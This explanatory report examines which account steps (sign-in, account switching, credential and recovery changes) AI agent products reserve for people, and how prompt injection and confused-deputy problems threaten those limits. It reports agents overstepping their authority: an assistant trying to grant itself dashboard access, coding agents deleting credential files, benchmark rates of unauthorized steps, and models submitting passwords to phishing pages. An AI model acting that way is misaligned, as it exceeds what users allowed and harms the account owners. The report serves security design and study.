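# Human-only login and credential changes as a boundary for AI agents

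## What happens when someone logs in, and what could be reserved for a person?

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by calling tools, such as a web browser, a command line or an email account. Much of the work people give agents involves systems that require a login, such as an expense system, a calendar or a code repository. Some companies that sell agents let them work inside a person's accounts but leave certain steps to the person, mainly signing in, switching accounts and changing credentials. A credential is anything that proves the right to use an account, such as a password, a one-time code or an API key (a long string that a program presents in place of a password). A human-only operation is a step that the product's rules reserve for a person.

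How much such a rule protects depends on what a login does. Most websites use the password for only a few seconds, then rely on something else.

### One login, step by step

To sign in to a webmail site, a person first types an identifier, often her email address, which picks out the account but doesn't prove that it is hers. Then she types a secret, usually a password, which the site checks against its records. Many sites also require a second factor, such as a touch on a security key or a six-digit code from a phone app. The app computes that code from the current time and a secret it shares with the site, and the code changes every 30 seconds, according to *Logging AI agents into web apps* (2026), a post by WorkOS, a company that sells login software. Any program that has the shared secret can compute the same code, so a correct code is good evidence that someone has the secret but weaker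 evidence that a person is at the keyboard.

All of this is authentication, which means establishing who, or which program, is making a request. HTTP, the web's basic protocol, has no built-in way to connect one request with the next, so a site that relied on HTTP alone would have to ask for the password at every click. MDN's *Session management*, a reference page for web developers, describes the usual solution. The server records that the user has signed in, generates a session ID and sends a copy to the browser. The browser stores the ID, normally in a cookie (a small piece of text that it attaches to later requests to the same site). When a request arrives, the server looks up the ID and decides what to allow, so the browser doesn't have to send the password again.

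Logging in starts a session, during which the site checks a cookie instead of asking for the person's credentials again. NIST's *Session Management*, part of the US standards agency's digital identity guidelines, treats the cookie as a short-term secret for a single session, not as an authenticator. The secret must come from an approved random generator, be at least 64 bits long, and stop working at logout or after a set time. One reason NIST gives for having sessions is that people who must continually present their credentials start looking for workarounds.

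A site treats whoever sends a valid session ID as the user. NIST's *B.6 Session Management*, guidance to an earlier edition of the same rules, calls the ability to hijack a session "as damaging as an authentication failure". A program can also use the cookie without reading it. A site can hide the cookie from scripts that run in its pages, which stops a malicious script from copying it elsewhere, but MDN points out that the script can still send requests from the user's browser, and the browser will attach the cookie to them. An agent that operates a signed-in browser is in much the same position, because the browser attaches the cookie to the requests that the agent's clicks trigger.

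Sometimes a user can log in without typing any secrets. Many sites rely on an identity provider, a separate service that confirms who the user is, as with the "continue with Google" buttons on shopping sites. The provider and the site keep separate sessions, so the provider's may still be open when the site's expires. As NIST notes, the provider can then confirm the user's identity again without asking her to prove it, and she signs in by pressing a button.

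### Permission, and how one program lends it to another

Authorization, not authentication, determines what a user may do. OWASP, a project that publishes security advice for software developers, gives the example in its *Authorization Cheat Sheet* of a web application where regular users and administrators can both log in, but only administrators can perform administrative actions. It advises developers to check permissions on every request, since an attacker needs only one unchecked path.

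A person can let a program use part of her account without giving it her login. The common method is OAuth, which *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) explains with the example of a photo-printing service that needs pictures from a photo-sharing site. If the owner gave the printing service her password, it could reach far more of her account than it needed. She could end that access only by changing the password, which would also cut off every other service she had given it to. Under OAuth, the printing service never sees her password because she logs in directly at a server trusted by the photo site and approves the request there. That server then issues the printing service an access token, a string that stands for a particular scope (these photos, say) and lifetime.

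It may also receive a refresh token, which it can use to get new access tokens when the old ones expire, so a moment's approval on the consent screen can give it access for a long time. NIST warns that such tokens may remain valid long after the person has logged out and left, and forbids sites from treating a token alone as a sign that the person is present.

### The operations at issue

Companies repeatedly consider seven account operations when deciding what to leave to a person. The operations differ in what they change and how long the change lasts.

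| Operation | What it changes | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Signing in | Opens a session in an existing account | The session, until it expires or someone ends it |
| Switching accounts | Changes whose authority later requests carry | Usually an open session in each account |
| Creating an account | Adds a new identity at a service | The account and its credentials |
| Changing a password or recovery address | Changes the secret the site accepts, or where it sends reset messages | Control over future logins |
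| Adding a passkey | Registers a cryptographic key that the site accepts in place of a password | Another way in, until someone removes it |
| Issuing an API key | Creates a secret that programs can use without a login page | The key, until it expires or someone revokes it |
| Approving an app's access | Gives another program a token of its own | The app's access, until the grant ends |

Switching accounts often requires no secret. On GitHub, where many programmers keep their code, the browser remembers several accounts and the user can switch between them from a menu without entering credentials again. GitHub built this for people with separate work and personal accounts, and for administrators who manage service accounts used in automation. A rule that restricted only the use of passwords would not cover this kind of switch, even though an agent that chose the wrong account could gain an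 administrator's powers.

Most of the other operations create standing access, meaning access that outlasts the task. API keys are the clearest example. Microsoft's *How does GitHub authentication work?* describes personal access tokens, which a user generates in GitHub's settings and gives to command-line programs in place of a password. The user can limit a token to one repository or organization, so it may give less access than the login used to create it. The token is also independent of that login's session, so closing the browser does not cancel it.

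Changing a password or recovery address can take an account away from its owner, and website designers worried about this well before agents existed. OWASP's *Authentication Cheat Sheet* gives the example of someone who forgets to log out of a public computer. The next person to use it may be able to set a new password if the site does not ask for the current one. OWASP recommends asking for the current password before changing either the password or the email address.

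### Agents, and how a stranger's text can steer them

In April 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote that an agent differs from a chatbot because it runs in a loop. The agent plans a step, acts, observes the result and adjusts until it finishes or needs a person. An agent asked to submit receipts from a business trip might transcribe each photo, pick out the amounts and file the claims. If the expense system then flagged a hotel charge as too high, the agent might ask whether to fetch the company's expense policy before trying again. Anthropic divides an agent into four components: the model, a harness of instructions and guardrails around it, the tools it can call, and the environment in which it runs, which determines the files, websites and systems it can reach.

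During that loop, an agent reads a lot of text that its user did not write. Prompt injection is text in a page, file or message that an agent wrongly follows as an instruction. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes it as an attempt to make the model do something the user did not ask for. Anthropic gives the example of an email in the user's inbox that tells the agent to forward the last ten messages to an outside address. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that a complete fix may never come, because a language model only predicts the next piece of text and draws no inherent line between instructions and data.

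A confused deputy is a program that uses one party's authority on a target that another party chose. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes a compiler on a shared computer that had permission to write in its own directory, where the billing records were also stored. A user named the billing file as the place for debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the bills because it had no way to keep its own authority separate from the user's. An agent with an open session can make the same mistake if it uses the account owner's authority on a target chosen by the sender of an email. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and advises designers to limit what a misled model can do, using safeguards that do not depend on a model.

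### Four places to enforce the rule

A company whose agent reads and answers a customer's mail may want only the customer to be able to change the account's recovery address. It can try to enforce this in the model's instructions, the agent's tools, the environment where the agent runs, or the mail service.

The easiest option is an instruction. In the text that the model receives before each task, the company writes that account settings are for the user alone. The instruction can cover situations that nobody listed in advance, because the model can apply it to an unfamiliar settings page. But it works only if the model complies. Anthropic writes in its documentation for Claude Code, a coding agent, that instructions "shape what Claude tries to do", while the surrounding program decides what to allow. If the model misreads a page or follows an injected message, an instruction alone won't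 stop it from changing the settings.

The company could instead give the agent no tool for changing settings. If the agent has only one function for reading mail and another for drafting replies, a model that has been persuaded to change a setting has no function that would do it. Claude Code offers a version of this, since a rule that denies an entire tool removes it from the model's context. A rule that leaves the tool in place and blocks certain commands is weaker. Anthropic warns that such a rule covers the form of a command that the model usually produces and is not a security boundary around the program. General-purpose tools are harder to limit, because a browser can open the settings page as easily as the inbox. The University of Vermont similarly advises its own Claude Code users that the agent's file tools and command line reach files by separate routes, so a control on one does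 not automatically cover the other.

Whatever a model tries, it can find only what is in its environment. The mail agent, for example, could run on a separate machine that receives copies of the messages and holds no password, cookie or key for the account. Slides from UT Austin on permissions for coding agents describe limits of this sort as "Enforced by the OS, not by good intentions". Such limits are easy to undermine by accident, because a person's login can leave a secret on the machine. Anthropic's *Authentication*, also written for Claude Code, shows how this happens in an ordinary product. A person logs in through the browser, and the program then stores the resulting credential in the system keychain on a Mac, or on Linux and Windows in a file that by default only that user's account can open. For automated jobs, where no one is present to log in, the user can generate a token that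 lasts a year. A person performs the login in each case, but whether the agent can get at the resulting credential depends on how the machine is set up.

The mail service is in a stronger position, because the change to the recovery address takes place there. It can require a signed-in user to prove their identity again before a sensitive change, even if it doesn't know that an agent is involved. Security engineers call this step-up authentication. GitHub's *Sudo mode* is an example. A signed-in user must authenticate again to change an email address, add a key for remote access, create a personal access token or authorize an outside app. The check keeps an agent out only if the agent cannot produce the proof. GitHub accepts a passkey, a security key, a password or a code from an authenticator app. For people who log in through a social account, it also accepts a code sent by email, which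 does little to stop an agent that reads the same inbox. After a successful check, GitHub doesn't require another for two hours, and each sensitive action restarts that period. If a person passes the check in a browser that an agent is also driving, the agent can use the remaining time.

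## Which account operations do AI products leave to people?

GitHub can require new proof of identity because it runs the site where the change happens. A company that sells an agent usually doesn't run the sites its agent visits, so it has to decide which steps the agent may perform and how a person takes over for the rest. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish their rules. Most of the steps they reserve for people involve signing in, and OpenAI has changed its position on that more than once in under two years.

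### Takeover in OpenAI's Operator

OpenAI released Operator on January 23, 2025, at first only to Pro subscribers in the United States. Operator had its own remote browser, which it viewed through screenshots and controlled by clicking, scrolling and typing. OpenAI trained it to ask the user to take over when a task required a login, payment details or a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to block automated programs), according to the company's *Introducing Operator* (2025).

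In a takeover, the agent pauses and the person operates the browser directly. Someone who had asked Operator to reorder her groceries would type her shop password into the remote browser herself, then hand back control for Operator to fill the basket in her account. OpenAI promised that Operator would not collect or take screenshots of what she typed during the takeover.

Operator's takeover requests were trained behavior, so they depended on the model recognizing a login page. A more reliable obstacle was that Operator didn't have the password unless the user had put it in the chat, which OpenAI later advised users not to do.

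OpenAI also limited what Operator could do once it was signed in. It was supposed to ask for approval before submitting an order or sending an email, and to decline banking transactions. On email and financial sites it ran in "watch mode", which required the user to supervise it closely. The user could log it out of every site with one click.

In July 2025 OpenAI folded Operator into its successor, ChatGPT agent, which kept Operator's takeover feature. On the product's help page, *ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI told users that cookies would persist between sessions, as in an ordinary browser. It also warned that an agent signed in to a website could read emails and files and change account settings. OpenAI has since withdrawn ChatGPT agent and directs users to a newer product, ChatGPT Work.

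### ChatGPT's cloud browser, before and after August 2026

ChatGPT Work handles longer tasks and can use a "cloud browser", which runs on a remote computer and keeps working after the user closes her laptop. When it launched in July 2026, its rule on logins was stricter than Operator's. The July version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* limited the browser to public pages. It accepted no credentials, used no password manager and completed no payments. If a site asked for a login, the task stopped, and ChatGPT could only return the page for the user to view. Any cookies the browser saved did not let it sign in anywhere.

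Even while OpenAI banned logins in the browser, ChatGPT could work with private accounts through connected apps. One of OpenAI's examples was tracking a package with details from a connected email account and a public tracking page. The email came through the app, so ChatGPT didn't need to log in through the browser.

The ban on logins lasted only weeks. OpenAI added a sign-in feature on August 25, 2026, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in*. According to the current version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT pauses when it reaches a supported sign-in page. A separate review model then checks the request and the destination of the user's details for signs of phishing (a fake page built to collect passwords). The user can see the web address and a preview of the form, and can inspect the live site before continuing. The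 user then types a username and password into a secure form, adds a two-factor code if the site requires one, and ChatGPT resumes the task in the signed-in session.

In a brokered sign-in, a secure form or a password manager passes the credentials to the site without showing them to the model. OpenAI says that the credentials go directly to the remote browser, that the model can't see the username or password, and that ChatGPT doesn't store them. The credentials still reach a computer outside the user's control, because the remote browser runs on one.

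The user also has to trust that the form ChatGPT presents leads to the right site, whereas in a takeover she works in the page itself. The phishing check and the preview address that problem, but the check depends on another model, and OpenAI concedes that its safeguards don't eliminate every risk. OpenAI has kept the takeover for tasks where ChatGPT gets stuck, and a user can ask for one at any time.

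The largest change from July is that the signed-in state now carries over to future tasks until it expires. Notebookcheck notes that the session cookie is stored on OpenAI's remote machine. The user can end the session from ChatGPT by clearing that site's data in the cloud browser's settings, and must then sign in again for the next task that needs the account.

Apart from the login, ChatGPT asks by default before it opens a new website. The user can instead let it approve addresses that look safe, or allow every site, though OpenAI does not recommend allowing every site. ChatGPT is also designed to ask for confirmation in the chat before an action that is hard to reverse or that creates a financial, legal or account commitment. An account change can therefore require the person's consent, but the agent still makes the change.

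### Anthropic's rules for Claude in Chrome

Claude in Chrome is an extension that lets Anthropic's model act in the user's own browser. Unlike a cloud browser that starts with none of the user's logins, this browser may already be logged in to dozens of accounts, so Claude may never encounter a login page. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* suggests using a separate browser profile without access to sensitive accounts such as banking, healthcare and government services.

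Under Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, Claude may not create accounts, make purchases, permanently delete files or messages, or follow instructions found in emails or web pages, even if the user permits it. Other risky actions require the user's explicit permission in every mode: granting authorizations, changing permissions settings and entering potentially sensitive information into websites. Claude is still supposed to ask before granting an authorization on a site where the user has said it may always act.

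Anthropic's guide doesn't define these terms. "Granting authorizations" would naturally cover an OAuth consent screen. "Modifying permissions settings" could mean changing who may open a shared document, changing what Claude may do, or both.

Signing in is on neither list, and a user can't tell from the two documents whether Claude may type a password she has given it. A password presumably counts as potentially sensitive information, which Claude could type with the user's permission. But Anthropic's safety article includes "Inputting sensitive data" among the things Claude may not do at all, and also describes confirmations for entering sensitive information. The article points users to 1Password for sign-ins, which avoids the question.

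A bigger conflict concerns the extension's permission modes. In "Manually approve", Claude proposes a plan and the user approves it. In "Automatically approve", the default in the side panel of Anthropic's Cowork product, an automated check reviews each action and blocks those it judges unsafe. In "Skip all approvals", according to the permissions guide, Claude doesn't pause to ask and "nothing checks its actions automatically". This contradicts the same guide's requirement that Claude get explicit permission for authorizations and permission settings in every mode.

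Anthropic does not reconcile the two statements. "Skip all approvals" may turn off only the extension's prompts and checks, with Anthropic relying on the model to stop and ask on its own, in which case the rule is only an instruction. Or the extension may still prompt for a few actions, and the description of the mode is too broad. A cautious user would assume that in this mode only the model's compliance prevents a misleading page from causing a new authorization. The guide also prohibits account creation without explaining what would stop it when nothing checks Claude's actions.

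### Sign-in through a password manager

A password manager stores a person's logins in an encrypted vault and can fill them in on websites, even when an agent is operating the browser. On October 8, 2025, 1Password opened early access to this kind of feature for customers of Browserbase, which provides browser automation for agents (1Password, 2025). In *Securing AI-driven browser workflows with Browserbase and 1Password*, 1P_Blake wrote that a person had to approve every request for a credential.

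1Password brought the method to Anthropic's agent on July 16, 2026. *1Password for Claude* (Cohen and Culea, 2026) gives the example of a person with expiring Audible credits who asks Claude to pick an audiobook from her wishlist. She first has to pair the 1Password and Claude desktop apps, which she does only once. 1Password checks the Claude app's digital signature to confirm that Anthropic published it, then asks her to approve the connection. Each new agent session gets its own cryptographic keys, so one session can't use a login she approved for another.

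When Claude reaches Audible's login page, it sends 1Password a request that names the site and may include a short reason. Because Claude writes that text and a malicious page might have influenced it, 1Password treats the whole request as unverified. It uses the text only to look for matching logins and displays it as plain text, so that nothing in a request can release a password or imitate 1Password's own windows.

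The 1Password desktop app then shows the person a prompt, outside the web page, with the matching login already selected. She can approve it, choose a different login or refuse. Anthropic's *Get started with 1Password for Claude* specifies that she confirms her choice with biometrics, such as a fingerprint. If Claude asked for her work account when the task called for her personal one, she could correct it by choosing the personal login.

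After she approves, the desktop app sends the login over an encrypted channel to 1Password's browser extension. The extension fills it in only if the page matches a website saved with that login, so a fake page at another address gets nothing. Claude stops reading the page while 1Password fills in the password and any one-time code, submits the form and confirms that the submission went through. If the submission fails, 1Password clears the values before Claude reads the page again. Cohen and Culea add that 1Password checks that no secrets remain exposed on the page after the fill.

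According to 1Password, Claude receives the login item's title, username or email address, and saved websites, and is told whether the login succeeded. The password and code never enter the model's context or pass through Anthropic's systems. This is a stronger separation than OpenAI's secure form provides, because a password used in OpenAI's cloud browser has to reach a remote machine.

The person approves the login with her fingerprint, but 1Password also supplies the one-time code, so the site gets no direct evidence that she was there. The integration runs only on Macs and doesn't currently support passkeys, so people who use passkeys still have to log in themselves. They may also have to do so with "Sign with Google" buttons, which 1Password warns may not work as intended.

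1Password hides its buttons and suggestions on any tab that an agent controls. Otherwise the agent could click on a suggested login just as the user would. 1Password calls this Agentic Mode, and it applies even if the user has never connected 1Password to Claude.

Both companies write that access ends when the task is complete, meaning that Claude can no longer have 1Password fill in that login. The extension discards its copy when the agent reports that it has finished, when the browser closes, or after nine hours at most. This doesn't log Claude out of Audible, where the session lasts as long as the site allows. 1Password states that once the agent has signed in, only the agent product's own safeguards govern what it does.

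The two companies describe their partnership differently on this point. Cohen and Culea write that Claude can update account details or complete a purchase, but Anthropic lists purchases as prohibited for Claude in Chrome.

In October 2026 the company extended the method to other firms' agents under the name 1Password for Agents. The agent proves its identity to 1Password with a digital key. 1Password tells the user which agent is requesting a login and why, and fills it in if she approves. She approves on a trusted device, according to TechRadar's *1Password will now let AI agents log in to accounts for you*. Reports differ on which agents it supported at launch. Engadget's *1Password will let you hand your data security over* lists Meta's Muse, SpaceXAI's Grok Bot, Anthropic's Claude Duet, OpenAI's ChatGPT Work and Dots, and Town. TechRadar lists only Muse and Grok Bot among the first,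 with the OpenAI and Anthropic products "coming soon". Engadget also reports that these agents cannot see usernames, whereas Claude can under the July arrangement.

The person approving has to trust the broker as well as the agent. Help Net Security's *1Password breached through hijacked employee GitHub account, customer names and emails stolen* (2026) describes an attack that 1Password began investigating on November 19. The attacker used an employee's GitHub account to copy source code and push malicious code to the company's servers. The malicious code then downloaded some customers' names, email addresses and account records. 1Password said the attacker never had access to the contents of customers' vaults.

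### Login commands in Claude Code

In Claude Code, "login" usually means logging in to the user's Anthropic account. This determines whose account the agent runs on, not which websites it can enter.

A user can start that login by typing `/login` at the prompt where she types her requests to Claude Code, or by running `claude auth login` in the shell, the operating system's command line. She can sign out the same two ways, with `/logout` or `claude auth logout`. The difference matters because Claude Code can run shell commands as part of its work.

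Anthropic's *Commands* marks two slash commands as running only when the user invokes them: `/verify`, which tests a code change, and `/deep-research`, which searches the web. Neither concerns accounts. The entry for `/login` gives its purpose but doesn't specify who may trigger it, so the documentation doesn't establish that all slash commands are reserved for the user. Most slash commands trigger fixed program code, while some, called skills, give Claude a prompt. Anthropic provides a setting that stops Claude from starting a skill on its own, and suggests it for tasks such as deploying an application.

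Two commands that grant or withdraw Claude's access to Claude Design, a separate Anthropic product, come closest to being explicitly reserved for people. If Claude's reply includes a request for `/design consent`, Anthropic tells the user to "type it at the Claude Code prompt yourself". This instruction leaves consent to the user, but it doesn't establish what would happen if the model tried to give consent itself.

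Logging in from the shell still involves a person, because the login runs through a web page. Anthropic's *Week 18 · April 27* (2026) announced that `claude auth login` would accept a code pasted in by hand when the browser couldn't connect back to the program. A person or program still has to get through the web page to obtain that code. Anthropic describes no comparable step for signing out.

Signing in to Claude Code can also create an API key. When a user signs in with an account on the Claude Console, where developers pay for the model by usage, Claude Code may store a login that renews itself or may create a key. Anthropic recommends the renewable login, but under some company settings Claude Code creates the key without asking, so a user may issue a key when she thinks she is only signing in. The command `claude setup-token` creates the year-long token for automated jobs. It takes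 the user through an authorization and then prints the token in the terminal. Anthropic limits that token to running the model.

Switching accounts can require even less of the person. She can keep her work and personal accounts both signed in by giving each its own configuration directory. After logging in to each once, she can choose between them with a setting when she starts the program, without entering a password. Employers can restrict logins to their own organization, and Claude Code will then exit at startup if a claude.ai login belongs to another. But Anthropic notes that `claude setup-token` doesn't enforce this restriction and can create a token in a different organization.

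Claude Code can also reuse a login that a person made for her own use when it runs as an agent on a remote computer. According to Anthropic, the command `/web-setup` connects her GitHub account to Claude Code's cloud sessions using the credentials that GitHub's command-line tool already stores on her machine.

### Where the products now draw the line

Since Operator, the person or a password manager has entered the secret in all of these browser products, and the vendors have designed the process so that the model doesn't see it. But agents may now do more with the account after login. In January 2025 OpenAI wanted users to watch Operator closely whenever it worked in their email. Its current help page for the cloud browser doesn't mention watch mode. OpenAI now suggests asking ChatGPT to reconcile invoices and update records in the user's accounting software, and says tasks can continue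 with the user's phone turned off. People also do less of the login itself. They used to control the browser themselves, and now they can approve a prompt with a fingerprint.

Credential changes get much less attention. The help pages for the cloud browser and Claude in Chrome don't list changing a password, adding a passkey or issuing an API key among the steps that only the person should take. General rules may cover some of these, since a new password is sensitive information and a changed recovery address is arguably an account commitment. Under those rules, the agent must ask first but can make the change itself if the person agrees. Account creation is the only operation creating lasting access that a vendor outright forbids its agent to perform.

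| Product | Operation | Who performs it | What the model sees | What persists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator and ChatGPT agent (2025) | Signing in | The person, in a takeover | No screenshots while the person has control | Cookies, until the user clears them or they expire |
| ChatGPT cloud browser (July 2026) | Signing in | Nobody; the task stops | No credentials | Cookies that don't sign it in |
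| ChatGPT cloud browser (since August 25, 2026) | Signing in | The person, through a secure form | Not the username or password | The session, across tasks |
| ChatGPT cloud browser (since August 25, 2026) | Making an account commitment | The agent, after confirmation | The page | The change |
| Claude in Chrome | Creating an account | The person; Anthropic prohibits Claude from doing it | Not applicable | The account |
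| Claude in Chrome | Granting an authorization or changing permission settings | Claude, with explicit permission | The page, in screenshots | The grant or new setting |
| 1Password for Claude (July 2026) | Signing in | 1Password, after the person approves | The login's title, username and saved websites | The site's session; Claude's use of the stored login ends within nine hours |
| 1Password for Agents (October 2026) | Signing in | 1Password, after the person approves | Not the password or one-time code | The site's session |
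| Claude Code | Signing in to an Anthropic account | The person, through a web page | Not specified | A stored login or API key |
| Claude Code | Switching between signed-in accounts | Whoever starts the program | Not specified | A stored login for each account |

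## Why reserve logins and credential changes in particular?

OpenAI and Anthropic leave sign-in to people more consistently than they leave changes to passwords, recovery addresses or keys. Reserving either for people needs a defense, because an agent can do more harm by deleting a shared folder or paying the wrong invoice than by typing a password. Five concerns could justify it: the model may leak a secret, a login gives the agent more access, some changes outlast the task, actions may be logged under the wrong party, and rules differ between accounts. These concerns don't all apply to the same operations, and a product can address some of them without involving a person.

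### How agents overstep

An agent can act against its user's wishes for several reasons. A hijacked agent follows an attacker's instructions, usually because of prompt injection. A mistaken agent gets the facts wrong, for instance by assuming a shared resource is a test copy. An overeager agent understands the goal but takes a step toward it that the user never approved. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* distinguishes these three and adds a fourth, a model with goals of its own, which the company said it was not seeing in practice at the time.

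Vivek Vuppala, who builds AI products for businesses, described an overeager agent in November 2026 in Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*. His team was testing a company assistant that could file requests for access to internal systems. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the assistant skipped the request and tried to grant the access itself. Nobody had attacked it or told it to do this.

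A rule about changing permissions would have helped if the application had enforced it, but a rule about logins would not have, because the assistant was already connected to the application. In the design that Vuppala now recommends, the application identifies the caller as an assistant and refuses the change. A separate service holds the credential for granting access and never exposes it to the assistant.

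*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) treats damage that an agent does while completing its task as a failure of authorization, not capability. In one example, three of four coding agents asked to tidy up a project deleted an old settings file of a kind that often holds credentials.

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran four models in three agent programs on 286 tasks they had built from 44 documented cases. In 19.2% of 6,864 runs, the agent took a step its instructions had not authorized. On 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressures and in 17.6% under malicious injections. The researchers deliberately left the forbidden actions possible, so these figures measure how often agents overstep when nothing blocks them.

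The programmer Simon Willison nevertheless worries more about injection than about accidents. This fits the numbers, because an attacker can pick the most damaging target, whereas an overeager agent's extra step usually serves the user's task. But Zhang and colleagues found that agents overstepped about as often when the step would cause direct harm (17.9%) as when it would not (20.8%), so a company can't assume that an agent will overstep less often with passwords than with calendar entries.

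### Keeping secrets from the model

Secrecy is one reason to reserve these steps, because a model's input rarely stays in one place. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) describes what can happen when a user pastes an API key into a chat. The software may copy the key into the conversation history, execution logs, the agent's memory, code that the model writes and error messages. Most of these are designed to keep information, so the user has trouble finding every copy later. For example, the withdrawn ChatGPT agent kept chats and screenshots in the history until the user deleted them, and OpenAI could then take up to 90 days to remove them from its systems.

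A secret can also reach the model without anyone pasting it. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 17,022 "skills", add-on packages of instructions and code for agents, and found credential leaks in 520. Among the problems caused by developers' carelessness, 73.5% came from debugging messages. When a programmer prints a key to check that it loaded, it normally appears only on her own screen, but agent software feeds printed output back to the model.

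Phishing is another reason to reserve logins for humans. *CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models by giving them login details for fictional services and directing them to a mixture of genuine and deceptive login pages. When the user supplied a link and asked the agent to sign in, the rate at which models submitted account details to the deceptive page ranged from 19.9% (Claude Sonnet 5) to 76.7% (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct). Every model also leaked details when the user only asked it to sort an inbox, though less often.

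Pages with the correct address but an unencrypted connection inflate these rates, and plenty of people would miss that problem too. Claude Opus 4.8 leaked in 90.6% of those cases, compared with 9.4% of cases with a misspelled address. The unencrypted pages made up an eighth of the test but, by the published rates, over a third of Opus's leaks. Even so, the 9.4% rate is high for something that guards a bank password.

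Asking the agent to be careful is a poor remedy. When the user's instructions stressed caution, the five commercial models leaked in at most 3.1% of the deceptive inbox cases, but they completed no more than 4.2% of the genuine ones. Checking the address worked better. When GPT-5-mini was given a site's official address and told to compare it with the page's address, it leaked in 22.4% of sign-in cases, down from 71.9%, and completed more of the genuine logins. A password manager makes the same comparison in ordinary code, so it doesn't depend on a model that could be misled.

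The password manager is also the best objection to justifying human-only login by secrecy, because it can hide the password from the model with no person present. A fingerprint prompt adds little secrecy beyond that. Kenney and colleagues, whose company sells a vault for agent credentials, ran 16 checks on their own product. Code in the agent's environment made an authenticated request to GitHub, and the researchers found no credential anywhere they looked in that environment. They concede that an agent without the secret can still use a connection destructively. On their 25-point priority scale, the vault lowers the score for a pasted secret from 25 to 4, but the score for a connection with too many permissions only from 20 to 15. The scores are the researchers' judgments, not measurements, though their order is plausible.

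### What a login opens up

Each extra account an agent can use adds to the damage it can do if it is hijacked, mistaken or overeager, even if no one ever learns the password. Agents sometimes make requests that their users would not have approved. An agent that can read only public pages may recommend a bad energy plan, but one signed in to the customer's utility account may be able to switch her to it.

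Logging in harms nobody by itself, which limits what the rule can do. When a person signs in herself, she chooses which account the agent can access, but that doesn't determine what the agent then does inside it.

A login is a useful place for an agent to stop because it is a single, recognizable event that comes before many actions whose effects are harder to foresee. Stopping there means that neither the user nor the product has to list every dangerous button on every site. An agent that can't log in to a user's shop account can't spend from the card saved there, even if a web page has persuaded it to try.

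Deletions and payments can do more harm than any login. Losing an irreplaceable archive, for example, may matter more to its owner than one more open session. A company should therefore restrict these actions too, but their risks don't justify letting the agent handle logins. Anthropic's auto mode, in which a second model reviews Claude Code's riskier actions, has more than twenty default block rules, which cover both mass deletion of cloud storage and searches for usable credentials. Kenney and colleagues would require human approval for transfers, deletion, outside publication, bulk exports and changes of privilege.

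Interruptions are a more practical complaint, since people use agents to avoid sitting through the task. Within weeks, OpenAI dropped its rule that any login ended a cloud browser task, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* gives users' wish not to be interrupted as a reason for replacing prompts with automatic review. But most sites require a login only once per session, whereas a coding agent may run hundreds of commands, so reserving logins causes far fewer interruptions than requiring approval for every step. Stopping may also have a benefit. Zhang and colleagues found that agents overstepped in 14.0% of runs in which they had consulted the user before finishing, compared with 21.6% of other runs. That is a correlation, and agents may have asked more often in tasks where the limits were easier to see.

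Vendors can reduce the interruptions further by keeping sessions open, as OpenAI now does, but then one sign-in covers tasks the user hadn't considered. She might sign in to her utility account on Monday to compare energy plans. If the session is still open on Friday when the agent reads strangers' forum posts, the account is exposed to any malicious instructions in those posts.

### Changes that outlast the task

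The argument from persistence is that a new passkey, API key or recovery address gives lasting access, which the owner may not notice and can't remove just by ending the agent's session. Anthropic's default block rules reflect the same worry. They cover installing SSH keys (which allow remote login to a computer), setting up scheduled jobs and changing the agent's own permissions.

The recovery address needs particular care because control of it helps determine who can reverse other changes to the account. OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) describes an optional setting for people at high risk of attack. It turns off password login, as well as recovery by email and text message, because an attacker who controlled the owner's mailbox or phone number could use those recovery methods to get in. The owner must rely on backup passkeys, security keys or recovery keys, and OpenAI's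 support staff can't help her if she loses them. An agent able to replace those keys could therefore lock her out permanently.

One objection is that most keys can be revoked, and automating some credential changes makes accounts safer. Kenney and colleagues list regular key replacement among the defenses that every deployment still needs, and a company with thousands of keys can hardly replace them by hand. This is a good reason not to reserve every credential change for humans. A dedicated program that swaps one limited key for another on a schedule is a much smaller risk than a general-purpose agent that reads strangers' emails and can create any key it likes. The objection is weak for recovery addresses, which people rarely need to change and which an attacker can use to lock out the owner.

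An owner can delegate what she wants on her own account, but a vague instruction is weak evidence that she has delegated a login or credential change. When Anthropic examined dangerous actions that its reviewing model had wrongly allowed, it found that in most cases the model had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change was treated as consent to overwrite the project's history. "Sort out my account" is similarly weak evidence of consent to a new recovery address. If the agent asks the owner when the change comes up, she can decide whether to delegate it. Her right to delegate does count against bans that she can't lift, such as Anthropic's ban on account creation, unless someone else has a stake in the account, as an employer often does.

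### Whose name is on the record

An agent that works through a person's login leaves a record in that person's name. Amazon Web Services' guidance *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission* warns that reusing human credentials for agents makes it impossible to tell agents' actions from people's in audit logs. Shared accounts cause a similar problem. If Vuppala's assistant had granted access through an administrator's account, the grant would have looked legitimate, and nobody could have found out later who wanted it or whether anyone had approved it.

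The agent vendor's records may not supply the missing information. OpenAI let employers retrieve conversations with the old ChatGPT agent for compliance, but those logs left out the agent's individual actions on its virtual computer. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that only 21.9% of organizations treat agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys. In February, NIST (2026) was still asking the public how to handle auditing and non-repudiation for agents. Non-repudiation means having evidence that stops a party from denying what it did.

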